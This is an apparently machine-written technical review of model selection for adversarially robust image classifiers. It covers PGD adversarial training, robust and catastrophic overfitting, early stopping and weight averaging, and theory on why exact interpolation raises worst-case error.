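# Model selection and generalisation for adversarially robust models: which standard machine-learning guidelines still hold

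## Standard training guidelines and worst-case error

An adversarially robust model keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input within a stated limit. The usual example is an image classifier, a program that labels pictures as, say, "cat" or "truck". An attacker who may shift each pixel by about 3% of its range can make an ordinary classifier mislabel most pictures, though a person would hardly see a difference. Special training methods reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. Researchers developed the usual rules about how long to train a neural network, how large to make it and which version to keep using unaltered inputs, so those rules may not hold for robust models.

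### Training, validation and overfitting

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of labelled examples called the training set. The usual procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, works out which direction of change in the parameters lowers the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the parameters a little that way. One pass over the training set is called an epoch.

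The goal is low error on inputs not used in training, so practitioners hold back two sets of examples. They use the validation set to make choices, such as which of ten models to keep, and the test set once, at the end, to measure the model they chose. Using one set for both would make the chosen model look better than it is, because the best of many scores on any set is partly due to luck.

A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples, such as a mislabelled photograph, and so does worse on new inputs. Its capacity is the range of functions it can represent, usually measured by the number of parameters. Regularisation is any technique that steers training away from needlessly complicated functions. Weight decay penalises large parameters, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and data augmentation adds cropped or otherwise transformed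 copies of the training images. Early stopping keeps the parameters from the point in training where validation error was lowest.

### The classical advice

For decades, the standard account of how much capacity a model should have and how long to train it was the bias-variance trade-off. Bias is error from a model too simple to express the pattern in the data. Variance is error from a fit that would change considerably with a different training sample. As capacity grows, bias falls and variance rises, so test error follows a U-shaped curve. It follows that practitioners should limit capacity to stay near the bottom of the U, and stop training before the model starts fitting noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote the textbook warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize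 poorly".

### What displaced it

Large neural networks did not behave this way. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. The network still reached 100% accuracy on its 50,000 training images, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives. With the true labels and the same settings, it again fitted every training image and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly.

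*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why that result is a problem for the classical account. If the architecture confined the network to simple functions, training error on random labels would have been high. It was not, so a cap on capacity cannot explain why the network generalised when the labels were real.

The same experiments weakened the case for explicit regularisation. On CIFAR-10, adding random crops raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31%, and adding weight decay on top of the crops left it at 89.05%. But on ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, switching off every regulariser lowered accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, and augmentation alone brought it back to 72.95%. The claim that regularisation hardly matters therefore holds for weight decay on CIFAR-10 but not for augmentation on ImageNet.

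Fitting every training example exactly, or nearly so, is called interpolation. Belkin and colleagues studied how test error changes as models grow past the size where interpolation first becomes possible. They used a model that passes each image through fixed random functions and learns only how to weight the results, and they trained it on 10,000 images from MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Test error followed a pattern called double descent. As they added random functions, it fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 functions, where the model was useless as a classifier. Beyond that point it fell again and ended below the lowest error of the small models.

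The peak plausibly occurs because effectively only one function fits the data at the interpolation threshold, and that function must bend sharply to pass through every noisy point. A much larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and common training methods tend to find a smooth one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that variance peaks near the threshold and then falls, so the bias-variance decomposition still holds, but test error no longer follows a U-shaped curve.

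In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same curve in deep networks when they varied training time and dataset size as well as model size. They defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with close to zero training error. Test error peaks when that number is close to the number of training examples. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so test error can fall, rise and fall again within a single run. Adding data can move a model back towards the peak. In one translation experiment, training on 4.5 times as many sentences gave a worse model. The effects were strongest when some training labels were wrong.

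Benign overfitting is a narrower idea, for which *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) gives three conditions: the model interpolates its training data, no model of its kind could be perfect on new data (because the labels are noisy, say), and yet its accuracy on new data is close to the best possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the smallest-norm linear model that fits the data. The number of directions in which inputs vary only slightly must far exceed the number of training examples. The fit can then spread the label noise over those directions, where it barely affects predictions on new inputs. Even in linear regression this is a special situation, and the 2022 paper argues against expecting it in general. Outside linear regression, the theory is much less developed, according to *Benign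 Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025).

### The modern rules

By 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, could describe training for as long as possible, with large overparameterised models (ones with more parameters than they need to interpolate), as standard practice. Written out with their reasons, the modern rules are these:

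- Train until the loss stops falling. Test error usually keeps improving or stays level past interpolation, and Nakkiran and colleagues concluded that early stopping helps only models close to the threshold.
- Prefer a large model. Past the threshold, extra capacity makes it easier to find a smooth function that fits.
- Expect little from explicit regularisation. SGD has a preference of its own: in linear models it settles on the solution with the smallest norm.
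- Add data. More examples leave less room for accidents, and the exceptions cluster around the threshold.
- Select the model with the best validation accuracy. Accuracy on held-out examples estimates accuracy on future ones directly, with no theory of capacity in between.

These rules rest more on practice than on proof. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still describes a complete theory of double descent as elusive. Not every current model is in the regime that made the rules famous, either. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, adds that many large language models are not overparameterised. Wilson defends large models without relying on double descent,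 arguing that a flexible model with a mild preference for simple functions will do well. A 150th-order polynomial shows the same behaviour if the penalty on its coefficients grows with their order.

### Adversarial examples and robust error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed models' vulnerability to such inputs to the way many small changes add up. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If each of *n* pixels changes by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the total by 196*m*. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this attack on a linear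 model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and its error rose to 99%. Deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make. The most common one, an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, lets the attacker change every pixel by at most ε. For colour images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ε is often 8/255, which is 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An ℓ2 ball instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels.

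With the threat model fixed, there are two error rates to keep apart. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define them for a classifier *f*, an input *x* with true label *y*, and the set *B(x)* of altered inputs that the threat model allows:

$$\text{standard error} = P\big[f(x) \neq y\big]$$

$$\text{robust error} = P\big[\text{some } x' \in B(x) \text{ has } f(x') \neq y\big]$$

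For robust error, the model fails on an input *x* if it is wrong at even one point in *B(x)*. Robust error can never be lower than standard error, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. Standard accuracy is 100% minus standard error, and robust accuracy is 100% minus robust error.

### Adversarial training and PGD

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each example:

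$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, δ for the change to the input, Δ for the set of allowed changes and ℓ for the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) based a practical method on this formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

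Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random change inside the allowed set and then repeats one step:

$$\tilde\delta = \delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell\big), \qquad \delta_{\text{new}} = \text{each entry of } \tilde\delta \text{ clipped to } [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$$

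Suppose an image has only three pixels, the limit ε is 8 and the step size α is 2, both in units of 1/255. The current change is (7, −3, −8), and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is (0.04, −0.002, 0.09). The step uses only the signs of the gradient, which are (+, −, +). Adding 2 in each of those directions gives (9, −5, −6). The first entry exceeds the limit, so clipping reduces it to 8 and the new change is (8, −5, −6). The three pixels have moved by +1, −2 and +2, which raises the loss by roughly 0.04 + 0.004 + 0.18 = 0.224. The second pixel moved by the full step although its gradient was tiny.

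Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps for every batch of CIFAR-10 images, then updated the parameters on the altered images as in ordinary training. With seven extra gradient computations per batch, training takes about eight times as much compute. Danskin's theorem partly justifies the parameter update, since it implies that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst input is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst input only approximately, but the adversarial training loss still fell steadily.

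Researchers also use PGD to test robustness, and its approximations matter more there. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a standard error of 12.7%. The same network's measured robust error was 43.9% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 54.2% under twenty. Every such figure is a lower bound on the true robust error, because a successful attack may exist even when the one tried fails.

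TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that minimises the loss on unaltered inputs plus a weighted penalty for how much the output changes under attack. The trainer can adjust the weight to trade standard error against robust error. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks and is the usual benchmark for robust accuracy. Gradient masking occurs when a model looks robust only because gradient-based attacks fail to find the input changes that would cause errors.

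### A different quantity

Almost all the evidence for the modern rules comes from measurements of standard error, which is test error on unaltered inputs. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that the theory and experiments that made regularisation look redundant measured this error. A rule that lowers standard error may not reduce error at the worst point near each input. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set even under attack. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%, but its robust test accuracy was 47%.

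There are hints both for and against applying standard training guidelines to worst-case error. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that a network's sensitivity to small input changes peaks at the interpolation threshold and then falls as the network grows, which favours large models. However, that sensitivity was measured around training images, and an attacker searches around new ones. Rice and colleagues found that robust test error rose late in training while the training loss kept falling, which counts against the advice to train for as long as possible. Error on the worst-served group in a dataset raises a similar doubt about rules that researchers tuned on averages. The question is which of the five rules still lower error when it is measured under the worst allowed change to each input.

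## Deciding when to stop training

The first of the five rules is to train until the loss stops falling. This conflicts with what Rice and colleagues observed in adversarially trained models, whose robust test error rose late in training. They called this robust overfitting. On all four image datasets they tested, the final model had a higher robust test error than an earlier checkpoint from the same run.

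### How much the extra epochs cost

In the main experiment, they trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They used ten-step PGD (PGD-10) for both training and testing, with a threat model that allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, started at 0.1, and they divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% just after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

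The table gives the same comparison for the other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model, and the best checkpoint here has the lowest robust test error. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Limit per pixel | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, final | Standard error, best checkpoint | Standard error, final |
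|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, the standard-error columns show a slight fall over the same epochs in which robust error rose by 6.6 to 8.2 points. Someone watching only accuracy on unaltered images would therefore have missed the problem, kept training and ended up with a less robust model.

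For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues used a different design, starting from a released robust model with 66.4% robust error and training it further at a learning rate of 0.001. Robust error first fell to 62.7% but later averaged 85.5%, with large swings from epoch to epoch. Standard error also rose, so the extra training made this model worse in general. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is less certain than on the smaller datasets.

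How much robust error rises after the best checkpoint also depends on the threat model. With the attacker limited to an ℓ2 ball of radius 128/255, it rose by only 1.2 points on SVHN and 2.7 on CIFAR-10.

### Learning-rate schedules

The best point came right after a sudden cut in the learning rate, but robust overfitting also occurred with gentler schedules. Rice and colleagues tried four on a smaller network, ResNet-18: many small cuts over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine-shaped decline, and a cyclic schedule that raises the rate to a peak and then lowers it to zero. These schedules made the error curves smoother, but the best checkpoint from each was worse than the best from the schedule with sudden cuts.

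With a cyclic learning-rate schedule, the best checkpoint comes near the end of the run, so deciding when to stop means choosing the number of epochs before training begins. In a form of adversarial training that needs less compute because it uses a one-step attack, 50 epochs on a cyclic schedule ended at 53.2% robust error, about as good as the 53.7% at the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run with sudden learning-rate cuts. Too few epochs left the model undertrained, and too many brought the overfitting back.

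Tuning the sudden cut in the learning rate helped a little. Lowering the rate to 0.006 at epoch 100, instead of 0.01, reduced the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, while lowering it only to 0.05 gave 49.3%. Robust error still rose afterwards. The level of the learning rate probably matters more than the cut, because on SVHN, where training began at 0.01, overfitting started before any cut.

### Reading a learning curve

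A learning curve plots error against epochs. To help detect robust overfitting, it should show robust error on the training images and on held-out images, along with standard error, and mark each change in the learning rate. Robust overfitting appears as held-out robust error that rises and stays up while training robust error keeps falling. A widening gap between the two is not enough evidence, because the gap also widens when both errors are falling and the training error is falling faster.

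*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu et al., 2020) reports an example from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the same two learning-rate cuts. Robust accuracy on training and test images stayed close until the first cut. Test robust accuracy peaked at epoch 103. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was 84% on training images and only 43% on test images, a gap of 41 points, compared with less than 10 for ordinary training.

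When error jumps around between epochs, a single bad epoch means little, and Rice and colleagues averaged their ImageNet curves over ten epochs to see the trend. A curve that is still flat at the end may only mean that the run was short. When they trained ResNet-18 with TRADES for 100 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90, robust performance did not decline, but it did with a longer schedule or a larger network. The decline can also start very early, as in one SVHN run where robust test error began rising after the ninth epoch. It is therefore safest to measure held-out robust error from the start, save a checkpoint whenever it falls, and continue well past the first learning-rate cut before choosing a checkpoint.

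### Catastrophic overfitting

Because PGD training takes a lot of computation, many people train with a single-step attack instead, usually the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the full-ε change to every pixel that Goodfellow and colleagues tried on their linear model. Training on FGSM examples can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to nearly zero within a few epochs or less, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or even rises.

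This collapse happens because one large step finds a damaging change only if the loss keeps rising along the way. Training can therefore lower the loss without making the model robust, by bending the loss surface so that it is low where the attack lands and high at points nearer the original image. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *SORA* by attacking a collapsed model with single steps of different sizes. The model had trained against steps of 8/255, and its accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. Many single-step attacks on such a model reduce the loss, and training on the resulting images tends to distort the surface further.

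Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse at a finer scale by saving a ResNet-18 every 100 batches as it trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Over one 100-batch interval, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

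Pan then measured training loss and accuracy under PGD-10 along the straight line from a running average of the parameters, which was still robust, to the collapsed parameters. The loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but the accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the parameters back. This explains why a collapsed run rarely recovers, but not what starts the drift.

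Two other recent papers describe the change in terms of what the model has learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed model had almost stopped using features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a model learns to react to a planted trigger pattern.

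The simplest way to detect catastrophic overfitting is to run a multi-step attack on a batch of training images. Rice and colleagues point out that this distinguishes it from robust overfitting. A model with catastrophic overfitting fails against attacks stronger than the one used in training, even on training images, whereas robust overfitting is a failure against the same attack on new images, so it shows only on held-out data. The same method can produce both. When they reduced the single-step attack from 10/255 to 7/255, their CIFAR-10 model no longer collapsed, but its robust error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% by the end of training.

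The multi-step attack must be strong enough to detect collapse. In Pan's collapsed model, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 fell towards zero. This is gradient masking, and anyone relying on the three-step attack would have thought the model was improving.

An earlier warning comes from the direction of the gradient. Teymourian and colleagues compare *g*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image before the attack step, with *g′*, the same gradient after it. If the loss is close to linear, the two point the same way and the cosine of the angle between them is near 1. For a small step of size α,

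$$1-\cos(g,g') \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\lVert h_\perp\rVert^2$$

where *h*⊥ measures how fast the gradient turns sideways along the step, relative to its own length. Single-step training already computes almost everything needed, so the check costs very little. In one CIFAR-10 run the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Pan used a related measure, the agreement between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, and saw it decline over the 200–300 batches before the collapse. An epoch in that experiment has about 380 batches, so a log that records one value per epoch would miss the warning.

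**Preventing it.** Most remedies make the single-step attack less predictable or keep the loss surface closer to linear:

- Random starts add noise to the image before the attack step. This often works, but Rice and colleagues still saw a collapse with the recommended step size when they trained to convergence. N-FGSM uses more noise and doesn't clip the result.
- Gradient alignment adds a penalty when gradients at neighbouring points disagree. It is effective on CIFAR-10 but slow.
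- Adaptive step sizes shorten the attack step when the loss surface curves.
- Changes to the loss discourage large changes in the model's output. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the usual loss with an upper bound on it that includes the squared change in output under attack. They report better robustness when they add this to existing single-step methods.

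SORA is an adaptive method. If *p* holds the signs of the gradient *g*, its step size is

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1 - p^{\top}g'/\lVert g\rVert_1}\right)$$

The ratio in the denominator equals 1 when the attack step has not changed the gradient, and the method uses the maximum step for any ratio of 1 or more. With ε at 8/255, a ratio of 0.9 also gives the maximum of 16/255, while 0.5 gives about 10/255 and 0 gives about 5/255. The method then draws a random step between zero and this value for each colour channel of each pixel.

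SORA's advantage shows mainly outside the usual benchmarks. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, Teymourian and colleagues measured 35.5% AutoAttack accuracy for SORA and 1.9% for N-FGSM. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, the difference was much smaller, at 18.6% against 15.5%. They also searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere. A remedy tuned on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on another dataset.

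Pan's remedy acts after the collapse has begun. The training program keeps a running average of the parameters, and when validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than 8 points below its best value, it replaces the current parameters with the average. Pan applied this to a strong single-step method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. Those two models had ended with about 7.5% AutoAttack accuracy. With the resets, four runs averaged 50.5% AutoAttack accuracy and none collapsed.

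The timing of the reset was critical. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed it by a single epoch, but the average had also drifted by then, and the final accuracy was 7.9%. The remedy also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average drifts there too. Four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The rule also can't catch every failure. In one run without resets, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed near 59% while test accuracy under 50-step PGD fell to about 26%.

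*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared about twenty lower-compute training methods under one protocol, with three runs each. The best single-step method on CIFAR-10, NuAT, reached 50.1% AutoAttack accuracy in less than half the time of PGD training with weight averaging, which reached 50.5%. But on CIFAR-100, NuAT reached only 14.4%, against 26.9% for the PGD method. Another method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points across its three runs. These results are a reason to run a single-step method several times on the intended dataset before choosing it.

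Early stopping is a poor remedy for catastrophic overfitting because the collapse can happen early in training. In the benchmark, plain FGSM training reached only 37.3% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with weight averaging and a checkpoint chosen by PGD-10 validation accuracy.

### Early stopping and its rivals

Early stopping works well against robust overfitting and needs little beyond a held-out set and attacks on it. Its main drawback is that the model misses whatever it could have learned in later epochs. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, early stopping kept a model with about 60% robust accuracy on its training images, more than 20 percentage points below the final model. It gave the smallest robust generalisation gap of the methods they compared, but not the highest robust test accuracy. Early stopping can also lower standard accuracy. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification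 Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that the best checkpoint for robust accuracy is often not the best for standard accuracy. Several methods therefore try to make the later epochs useful.

**Weight averaging** keeps a second set of parameters that follows the first slowly. After each training step, the program updates the average:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$$

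With τ at 0.9995, the average mainly reflects the last 2,000 steps, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10, from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 17.0% to 19.8% on Tiny ImageNet. It added about 1% to training time on CIFAR-10.

Averaging probably gains less than six points over a well-chosen single checkpoint. The benchmark's PGD model without averaging had 48.4% accuracy under PGD-10, while Rice and colleagues' early-stopped ResNet-18 had about 53%. The benchmark used a smooth learning-rate schedule, which Rice and colleagues had found to give worse best checkpoints, but other differences between the set-ups may also have contributed to the gap.

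Averaging a model's parameters over training doesn't remove the need to decide when to stop. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) found that, without extra data, the averaged model also became less robust after the learning rate dropped, as the average included more and more parameters from overfitted epochs.

**Learned smoothing** combines weight averaging with softer training labels. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first train teacher models, then train the final model to match both the correct labels and the teachers' class probabilities. Across five datasets, this raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and standard accuracy, where early stopping is weakest, by 3.72 to 6.68 points.

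Whether the method can replace early stopping depends on the dataset. Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, found that it cut the difference between the best and last checkpoints to almost zero on CIFAR-10 but left a large difference on SVHN. They nearly eliminated the difference on SVHN too with an algorithm that tunes the method's settings automatically. They also warn that the benefit of averaging may depend strongly on when it starts and how quickly it discounts old parameters.

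**Adversarial weight perturbation** applies a worst-case change to the parameters as well as to the images. Wu and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_\theta \max_v \rho(\theta+v), \qquad \lVert v_l\rVert \le \gamma\lVert\theta_l\rVert \text{ for each layer } l$$

where ρ is the usual adversarial training loss and *v* is the change to the parameters. For each batch, the program first attacks the images. It then finds a small change to the parameters that raises the loss on the whole batch, computes the training update at those changed parameters, and finally takes the change away again. This favours parameters around which the loss stays low, and in their experiments such models had smaller robust generalisation gaps.

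According to *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), the gain from weight perturbation comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting. A small perturbation improved the best checkpoint somewhat, but a large one made it much worse. The perturbation size γ therefore needs tuning, whereas early stopping has no comparable setting.

### Recipes that still need early stopping

In ordinary PGD training, robust test accuracy still peaks partway through and then declines, as Lee and Chung (2026) again found in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. Pan and Yao choose the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10 for every method in their benchmark, including PGD training with weight averaging.

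Distillation, which trains a student model on a robust teacher's class probabilities, may or may not need early stopping. Lee and Chung found that a teacher from the best epoch of an earlier run reduced robust overfitting in the student, while a teacher from the last epoch made it worse. Highly robust teachers from other research groups gave mixed results. The student did better when the teacher made low-confidence predictions on training images that the student could not learn robustly. Until someone has tested a particular teacher and student together, it is safer to assume that the student will overfit.

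A different formulation of adversarial training may remove the need to stop early. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) has the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one, instead of the loss that the trainer minimises. This margin corresponds more directly to causing an error. The work reports that this change eliminates robust overfitting, but elsewhere says only that the method mitigates the problem.

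Large amounts of extra training data can also stop the steady rise in robust error, but the last checkpoint is still a risky choice. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images with machine-generated labels, robust test error no longer climbed steadily, but it varied by almost 10 points between epochs late in training. It averaged 47.1% over the final epochs, compared with 40.2% at the best checkpoint.

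## Why fitting the training data exactly costs more under attack

Early stopping keeps a model that has not yet fitted all of its training data. The modern rules treat an exact fit as harmless, and researchers have proved that it can be for standard error. Proofs now show that an exact fit increases worst-case error, at least in simple models. Deep networks are harder to analyse, and researchers have proposed several explanations of why they overfit under attack.

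### Ridge regression without noise

Donhauser and colleagues chose a problem in which an exact fit ought to be safe. Each input *x* is a list of *d* independent standard normal numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of them, ⟨θ\*, *x*⟩, with no noise at all. The true weight vector θ\* has length 1. There are *n* training examples, fewer than *d*, so many weight vectors fit all of them exactly. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

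$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\big(y_i-\langle\theta,x_i\rangle\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

As the penalty λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the smallest-norm vector that fits every example. Gradient descent without a penalty converges to the same vector, and stopping it early has much the same effect as a positive λ.

The error in the estimate θ̂ has two parts. Let *a* be the error along the direction of θ\*, and let *b* be the length of the part of θ̂ at right angles to θ\*, which ought to be zero. On a new input the prediction is off by ⟨*x*, θ\* − θ̂⟩, a normal variable with variance *a*² + *b*². The standard risk, meaning the expected squared error on unaltered inputs, is therefore

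$$R=a^2+b^2$$

and the two parts count equally.

Now suppose an attacker may add to *x* any vector δ of length at most ε that is at right angles to θ\*, so that the true label stays the same. This moves the prediction by ⟨δ, θ̂⟩. Only the orthogonal part of θ̂ contributes, so the best attack points along that part and moves the prediction by ε*b*. The attacker picks the sign that adds to the existing error *r*, which makes the squared error (|*r*| + ε*b*)². The average of |*r*| is √(2*R*/π), so the robust risk is

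$$R_\varepsilon=R+2\varepsilon b\sqrt{\frac{2R}{\pi}}+\varepsilon^2b^2$$

The parallel error *a* affects performance under attack only through *R*, while the orthogonal error *b* affects it through *R* and both of the other terms. An estimator that reduces *b* by accepting more *a* can therefore do worse on ordinary inputs but better under attack.

A ridge penalty makes exactly this exchange. Donhauser and colleagues derived the risks in the limit where *d* and *n* both grow large with a fixed ratio γ = *d*/*n*. For noiseless labels their formula reduces to

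$$a=\frac{\sqrt{(1-\gamma+\lambda)^2+4\gamma\lambda}-(1-\gamma+\lambda)}{2\gamma},\qquad R=a-\lambda\frac{da}{d\lambda},\qquad b^2=R-a^2$$

For γ = 2 and ε = 0.4, as λ tends to zero, *a* approaches 0.5, *R* approaches 0.5 and *b*² approaches 0.25. The robust risk therefore approaches 0.5 + 0.226 + 0.04 = 0.766. With λ = 0.2, the square root is √2.24 = 1.497, so *a* = 0.574. The derivative is 0.285, which gives *R* = 0.574 − 0.057 = 0.517 and *b*² = 0.188. The robust risk falls to 0.517 + 0.199 + 0.030 = 0.746. The same steps at γ = 5 give the lower half of the table.

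| *d*/*n* | Penalty λ | *a*² | *b*² | Standard risk | Robust risk, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | tends to 0 (exact fit) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |
| 5 | tends to 0 (exact fit) | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.800 | 1.054 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.859 | 0.024 | 0.882 | 0.979 |

Each penalty is close to the best one for its ratio. They cut robust risk by about 3% and 7%, which is a modest improvement at this attack size. At *d*/*n* = 5, the exact fit has lower risk on ordinary inputs than a model that always predicts zero, but higher risk under attack. The zero model has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its risk is 1 with or without an attack.

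The orthogonal error arises because there are too few examples: the training inputs span only *n* of the *d* dimensions. The smallest-norm fit is the projection of θ\* onto that subspace, and *b* measures how far the projection tilts away from θ\*. Raising λ slightly from zero lowers *b*² by about 2λ/γ², whereas standard risk rises only in proportion to λ². Some penalty therefore helps against an attack of any size, but tuning λ on standard risk would set it to zero.

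### Robust logistic regression

The regression model above was deliberately trained without attacks, because ordinary adversarial training prevents a linear regression from interpolating. The adversarial loss is the usual squared error plus a ridge penalty of ε² and another term that grows with the weights. A linear classifier, by contrast, only has to get the sign right, so in high dimensions it can classify every training point correctly even under attack, as deep networks do.

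Donhauser and colleagues also studied logistic regression trained on ℓ∞ attacks, with labels that depend on a single coordinate of the input. Without a penalty, training leads to the classifier with the largest robust margin, which keeps the worst-placed training point as far as possible on the correct side of the decision boundary after the attack. Their formulas and simulations show that a classifier trained with a positive penalty has lower robust risk than this one. Early stopping also lowered robust risk. Unlike in the regression case, standard risk improved too.

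The unpenalised classifier still had the higher robust risk when the researchers repeated the training with attacks that could not cross the true boundary. They did this to test whether hidden label noise explained the result. An attack can push a training point near the boundary across it, which makes the point's label wrong, and at ε = 0.1 this happened to about 8% of the points.

One proposed explanation is that fitting the training data exactly makes the classifier less sparse. An ℓ∞ attack does damage in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights on irrelevant coordinates, so a classifier with many small weights is fragile. Maximising the margin of the worst training point requires many such weights, because in high dimensions the training points are nearly at right angles and each needs its own adjustment. A penalised classifier is closer to maximising the average margin, which a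 sparse solution can do. In simulations, robust risk closely followed how spread out the weights were. The explanation remains a conjecture, and it relies on the true rule being sparse.

A further experiment separates the effect of fitting the data exactly from the effect of label noise. Donhauser and colleagues flipped more training labels until no linear classifier could fit them all under attack. Beyond that point, the robust risk of the unpenalised classifier fell below its value with perfect labels. A classifier with a well-chosen penalty still did better at every noise level, so the result is not a reason to flip labels.

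### A lower bound for every interpolator

These results concern particular interpolators, and a cleverer one might escape the cost. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, rule that out for regression with noisy labels. In their setting:

- Labels are *Y* = *f*\*(*X*) + ξ, where the noise ξ is normal with variance σ².
- Inputs lie in the *d*-dimensional unit cube, with a probability density that is bounded above and never close to zero.
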